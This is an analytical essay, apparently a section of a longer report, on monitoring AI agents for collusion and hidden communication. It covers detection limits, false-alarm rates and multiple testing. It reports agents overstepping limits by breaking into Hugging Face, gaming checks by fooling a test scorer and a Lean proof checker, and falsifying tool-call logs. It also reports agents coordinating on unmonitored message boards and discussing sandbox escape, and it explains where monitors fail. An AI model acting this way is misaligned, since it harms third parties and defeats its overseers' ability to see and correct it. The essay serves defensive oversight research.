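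Exact copies are a counterexample to Ghanem's bound. Suppose an agent sends either X ten times or Y ten times, and honest agents send X 50% of the time while colluding agents send it 55% of the time. The divergence between honest and colluding agents is 0.005, whether it is measured over all ten messages or any one of them. If the monitor sees one message in ten, Ghanem's bound allows a divergence of only 0.0005 and a gain over chance of about 0.016. But a monitor that raises an alarm whenever its one message is X has a gain of 0.05.

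Agents often repeat themselves, for example by quoting earlier messages or copying a bid from a tool call into an email. Partial records may therefore contain more evidence than the bound suggests, and monitors may be able to detect covert channels that the bound implies they can't.

Correlation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose two messages are each equally likely to be X or Y, whether the agents are honest or not. Honest agents' messages match half the time, and colluding agents' match 55% of the time. The divergence is again 0.005 for a monitor that sees both messages, but zero for one that sees only a single message. Che and colleagues describe models in which a monitor taps only some of the links between two parties and everything it intercepts looks innocent.

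The only bound that holds however the messages are correlated is ε_ρ ≤ ε, because removing messages can't add evidence. To get a tighter bound, the hospital would need to know how the missing messages relate to the ones it has.

### Whether the limit binds every behavioural monitor

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) claims more broadly that hidden communication sets a lower bound on detection error that "no purely behavioral analyzer can cross". The argument starts from the entropy, or unpredictability, of an agent's messages, which is high enough for agents to hide several bits per token (a word or part of a word) while staying close to the normal distribution of messages. Chu adds that the best detector for one encoding will not recognise an arbitrary new one.

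Entropy alone does not imply a bound on detection error. It limits how much agents could hide if they matched honest traffic, but they may be unable to match it. Two agents that use a crude code may be easy to detect even if their messages have high entropy. A detector's failure on an unfamiliar code also does not establish an information limit, because the record may contain evidence that a better detector could find.

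The claim is correct for a fixed record with a given divergence. But a behavioural monitor can sometimes collect another record, for example by replaying an agent's decisions. Suppose the hospital's log looks the same whether or not supplier B's agent follows a code, so ε is 0 and no detector can do better than chance. The hospital then obtains the agent's prompts and the same model. For ten past decisions, it rewords the message that the agent received and runs the agent again.

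Suppose B repeats its original action 90% of the time if it is honest, because the meaning of the message has not changed, but only half the time if it was following a code in the wording. A monitor that flags B when it repeats six or fewer of its ten actions would flag an honest agent 1.3% of the time and a colluding one 83% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Denamganaï's experiments found the same kind of difference between a partner and an outsider.

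The theorem still holds under replay, which produces a new record with its own divergence and ceiling on detection. That divergence may also be zero if the agents' covert code is not in the wording.

Other records can have the same effect. The identically worded reports in de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's experiment had a divergence of zero, but a log of failing tests let the judges catch the defects. Ghanem accepts this point in part, noting that the analysis assumes a passive monitor and that intervening in the traffic could change the limit. A monitor already near its ceiling benefits more from new evidence than from a better way of combining the evidence it has.

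### Why a bound on hidden bits does not bound harm

A limit of 2.2 hidden bits in 100 rounds may still allow collusion. Ghanem's planned experiments use only one to three bits per round. Two suppliers need a single bit to settle which of them will win an auction, whether the contract is worth £1,000 or £10 million. If they had agreed on a rota before the hospital started its log, one hidden bit might be enough to start the rota.

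Agents can do harm without hiding any bits, as when they coordinate through aligned incentives. Chu also cites work by Guo and colleagues in which agents colluded through open statements that were individually true. A test for hidden codes does not address either case.

A bound on hidden bits is more useful when the harm requires a lot of data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* concerns attempts to smuggle a model's weights out through its ordinary replies. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 800 billion bits. Under the square root law with the earlier constants, hiding that much would take about 10²⁵ rounds. Even if each message could perfectly hide 3 bits, it would take about 270 billion messages.

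The divergence between the covert and honest distributions limits the harm that shows up in the record, unlike the number of hidden bits. If an auction's price always falls within a £10,000 range and the total variation distance is 0.05, collusion can change the average price by at most 0.05 × £10,000, or £500. If the two distributions match exactly, bids included, the hospital pays the same on average as it would under honest competition.

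The hospital can use this limit only if it knows how honest suppliers would have bid, which depends on costs it cannot see. A rigged auction in a month when gloves are cheap to make may look exactly like an honest auction in a month when they are expensive. The limit also doesn't cover harm outside the record, such as thinner gloves or higher prices for another hospital.

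## False alarms, review time and unmonitored channels

A detector that performs well below the theoretical ceiling can still raise more alarms than anyone has time to check. When covert interactions are rare, nearly all of its alarms come from honest agents. The cause was simpler in two large incidents in 2026, where the agents wrote to each other in readable messages, but for weeks either no monitor was reading them or staff saw the signs and let the agents continue.

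### Precision when collusion is rare

Suppose the procurement platform handles 1,000,000 interactions a day, of which 10 are covert. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm. These figures are invented. The detector flags 8 of the covert interactions and 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, of the honest ones. Checking 1,008 alarms takes 252 hours, which is a day's work for more than 30 people.

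Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of interactions that are covert, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

So 8 of every 1,008 alarms, or 0.8%, come from covert interactions. An alarm is strong evidence because it is 800 times as likely for a covert interaction as for an honest one. But the odds that an interaction is covert start at about 1 to 100,000, so an alarm raises them only to 1 to 125.

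Catching all ten covert interactions would raise precision to 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to 7%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million. Setting a threshold for that rate by the conformal method would take at least 124,999 interactions known to be honest.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90% of the covert interactions they check and wrongly confirm 1% of the honest ones, they will confirm about 7 covert interactions and 10 honest ones, so most of the confirmed accusations will be false.

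### What a stricter threshold misses

The platform can reduce the workload by raising the alarm threshold, but it will then miss more covert interactions. The rates in this table are also invented.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | False alarms a day | Covert interactions caught | Covert interactions missed | Review hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2,502 |
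| 0.1% | 80% | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 252 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 100 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| 0.001% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Loosening the threshold one step from its strictest setting catches three more covert interactions and takes about 8 hours of review for each. The next step takes about 75 hours per additional interaction caught, and the last takes about 1,500.

The strictest threshold may still be a good choice if the same agents collude repeatedly. Suppose all ten covert interactions belong to one pair of suppliers. If the detector has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it has an 89% chance of flagging the pair at least once that day, with three hours of review. If the interactions belong to ten different pairs, it will miss about eight of them. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a detector that can't recognise a pair's code may miss it every time.

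### Testing every pair and every group

The platform may prefer to test pairs of agents instead of single interactions, since collusion takes at least two agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triples. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight.

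At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, testing every pair would produce about 719 false alarms. Testing every triple would produce about 287,000, which would take 72,000 hours to check.

The simplest way to control false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. It works even when the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 719,400 pairs at 5%, the platform has to test each pair at a false-positive rate of about 1 in 14 million.

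In the earlier shuffling example, the suspicious pair scored four standard deviations above the shuffled average. If the shuffled counts follow a normal distribution, that is well above the corrected threshold of about 2.6 for ten pairs. But among 719,400 honest pairs, about 23 would score that high by chance, and the corrected threshold rises to 5.3. Without the normal assumption, the platform would need at least 14 million shuffles of a pair's record, instead of the few thousand used in the earlier test, to show that a result was rare enough to pass the corrected threshold.

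Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false accusation. A platform that can tolerate a few may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are honest. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each pair, the platform calculates a p-value, the chance that an honest pair would look at least this suspicious, and ranks the pairs from the lowest p-value up. It then finds the last rank k where

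p-value ≤ k × q/m

and flags every pair up to that rank. Here m is the number of pairs and q is the tolerated share of false alarms. With q at 10%, the tenth pair on the list needs a p-value no higher than 1 in 719,400, which is about 20 times easier to meet than the Bonferroni threshold. The guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of correlation, but it may not cover pairs that have a supplier in common.

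Both corrections make real collusion harder to detect, so it helps to run fewer tests. If each of the 1,200 agents bids against only 20 others, the platform can test just the 12,000 pairs that bid against each other, which relaxes the Bonferroni threshold to 1 in 240,000. It would then miss any two agents that coordinate without bidding against each other. The light workload of Kaur and colleagues' monitor in a market of 100 bidders also depended on having few pairs to check.

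### Sampling, screening and escalation

With 252 hours of review time, the platform could skip the detector and read 1,008 interactions chosen at random. The sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten covert ones. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare collusion, but it can reveal a common problem that the detector wasn't designed to notice.

Screening means running a quick test on everything and having people review the cases that score highest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes how regulators of wholesale electricity markets routinely screen bids and prices for signs that generators are withholding capacity together.

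Escalation puts a more resource-intensive test between the screen and the reviewers. For the gloves, this could be a replay test or a check against delivery records. Suppose it detects 90% of the covert interactions among the 1,008 alarms and clears 98% of the honest ones. Reviewers then have about 27 alarms to check, which takes 7 hours, and about 7 are correct. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If harmless shorthand between two suppliers sets off both tests, escalation won't remove the false alarm.

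The platform can also group alarms by pair with almost no extra work. If 1,000 false alarms fell at random on 719,400 pairs, on average fewer than one pair would get two or more, so a pair with eight would stand out. In practice, false alarms cluster because a pair's honest habit can set off the detector every day. A reviewer who clears such a pair once may be able to dismiss its later alarms quickly, but would still have to notice if the pair started to collude.

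### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

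The agents used a shared store of software packages inside OpenAI as a message board. Their messages were full of abbreviations and hard to follow without context, but were recognisable as questions, offers of help and results in English. Fixed search patterns sorted about 93% of the board's entries by type, though most were fragments of encoded files. Some agents added cryptographic signatures, which proved who had sent a message without concealing its contents.

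The traffic did not look ordinary, so this was not a covert channel in the information-theoretic sense. According to OpenAI, there was so much of it in early July that the package store stopped working. Its technical report on the incident, published in August, lists several occasions when people noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents continued to use the board |
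| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After the store failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the store offline and replaced it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
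| July 19–20 | Another security alarm led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the breach. OpenAI publicly named its models five days later.

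The June 27 alarm was a true positive. The person who received it learned about the message board and let the test continue, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. OpenAI says its incident response leaders still did not know in early July how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

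OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research like this. It now aims to monitor every model that is connected to tools, and says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing, but the company is making the claim about an incident it already understood. The claim also doesn't establish how often the system would page staff about harmless work.

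Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff then can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That would probably have stopped the test in June. But a detector like the platform's, with 1,008 alarms a day, would send staff one every 86 seconds, so a rule like this can cover only a small share of them.

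### The cost of reviewing the incident

Wijk and colleagues measured the workload of a real review, although theirs was a retrospective investigation rather than routine monitoring. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so 15 minutes per alarm is optimistic for long agent runs.

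The researchers therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covers the analysis of the message board. If each of the platform's alarms cost as much to investigate, one day's alarms would cost about $300,000. Investigating an alarm about one bid should cost far less, because it involves much less text.

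The AI reviewers were fast but unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, but the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. Together the reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it difficult to check.

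GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The researchers did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may be describing different records. In either case, the number of falsified calls found in a log is a minimum, since successful tampering would be hard to see.

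A reviewer with limited time could have started with the agents whose tasks looked impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22% of the test's 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### A message board on a public wiki

On September 4, 2026, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It described a different board, on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can read and edit. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks, sharing test answers and discussing how to get around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) gives the period as roughly two months.

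The agents' posts were public, and a script that only counted edits would have flagged them on the first busy day. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, or one every six months. The agents then made nearly 17,000, or about 400 a day if they took six weeks.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is good but indirect. The agents said they were OpenAI's, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. The number of names may differ from the number of agents, since an agent can use several names.

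Accounts differ on what the agents were meant to do. Ars Technica describes a probable test of hacking ability, while *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a web research benchmark. ICTbusiness dates the activity to the spring, but the story became public only when the researchers published their report in September.

By September 9, volunteers had found agents on at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers still finding new sites a day later. Wijk and colleagues mention similar reports of improvised boards involving another developer's agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to create their own communication systems more often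 as they become more capable.

### Invisible traffic and traffic that nobody reads

A monitor can miss collusion because the traffic is statistically invisible or because coverage is missing, and the two problems need different remedies. Covert traffic is statistically invisible if it looks the same as honest traffic even to a monitor with the full record. Coverage is missing if the record exists but never reaches a monitor. An operator can often tell which problem it had by running the detector on the missing record afterwards. If the detector finds the collusion, the problem was coverage. Otherwise, the detector may be weak or the traffic may be close to statistically invisible, and those two explanations are much harder to tell apart.

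Both message boards would have been easy for anyone monitoring them to detect, so they provide no evidence about how well agents can hide messages in ordinary traffic. They also don't show that agents rarely hide messages this way, because people are much more likely to discover a readable board than a hidden code.

Even a perfect detector misses messages in channels it doesn't read. Suppose a monitor reads the channels that carry 30% of covert messages and catches 80% of the covert messages in them, or 24% overall. Perfecting the detector would raise this to 30%, whereas doubling its coverage would raise it to 48%. These figures are invented, and a real operator would struggle to estimate its coverage because it would have to know about the channels it had missed. OpenAI can require its agents' traffic to pass through points it monitors, but the hospital can't do this for agents that run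 on its suppliers' servers.

### Agents that report cheating

Other agents may notice cheating in places that an operator does not monitor. Google DeepMind observed this in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which The Indian Express dates to September 3, 2026. The researchers asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They gave the agents a public board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a way to report problems, and told them not to cheat.

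Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes an agent that found the checker would accept proofs that did not prove the intended statement. The trick spread in about 27 minutes, through the library and private messages. The agents had correctly solved 37 problems before then, and they used the trick to pass the other 34. Only the first agent to solve a problem got credit for it, so honest agents kept losing problems to agents that cheated.

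About 9% of the agents cheated from the start, and another 5% followed the rules at first and then cheated. About 24% became whistleblowers, though nobody had told them to intervene, and the other 62% never noticed. The whistleblowers tested suspicious proofs, warned other agents and filed bug reports, and some suggested checking each finished proof against the original statement.

The agents' reports did not stop the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the reporting channel in real time, and the agents could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem. Even OpenAI's new 30-minute target for notifying staff would have been too slow for a trick that spread in 27 minutes. To make such reports useful, a platform may need an automatic response, such as freezing the disputed results until a person can check them. An agent could then delay an honest rival by making a false report, so a freeze should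 be short and easy to reverse.

### Open channels and colluding informants

The DeepMind paper argues that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. It recommends giving them attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. The message boards partly fit this argument, because OpenAI had given the agents in its cybersecurity test no approved way to talk to one another, and they improvised their own.

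But DeepMind's experiment did not test the claim, because all of its agents had approved channels, which helped to spread the trick. OpenAI's own incident also complicates the argument, because the company believes that its agents began to use improvised channels partly because training with an official collaboration tool had taught them that working with other agents is useful. A useful experiment would give the same tasks to groups of agents with and without an approved channel, and count the unapproved channels that each group created.

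An open channel helps researchers working on the same proofs share results, but rival bidders can use public information to collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes how container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements, until the European Commission made them stop publishing their intentions. The hospital should therefore let suppliers' agents ask it questions in a monitored channel, but should probably not give them a place to discuss prices with one another.

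Informants could also collude with the agents they are meant to report. In DeepMind's study, 38% of the agents either reported the cheating or joined in, and about 63% of those became whistleblowers. If five agents notice a cheat and each independently has a 63% chance of reporting it, the chance that all five stay silent is less than 1%. If they are copies of one model and all decide the same way, the chance rises to 37%. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents can make the same choice, since more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began joined in.

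Competition authorities deal with this problem by rewarding the first member of a cartel to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel, and proposes similar rewards for AI agents. The reward sets each member's interests against the group's. That may fail with agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, some of which risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that its owner can copy or restart under a new name also has less to lose from a penalty. Rewarding the supplier that owns the agent seems more promising, because the supplier has money and a reputation to lose.

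Before the platform relies on informants, it can test them by planting some cheating and counting how many of the planted cases they report and how many honest deals they report by mistake. It should run the test both with informants that use the same model as the cheating agents and with informants that use a different one. If the first group reports far fewer of the planted cases, the platform should treat silence from agents that share a model with the suspects as weaker evidence of honesty.
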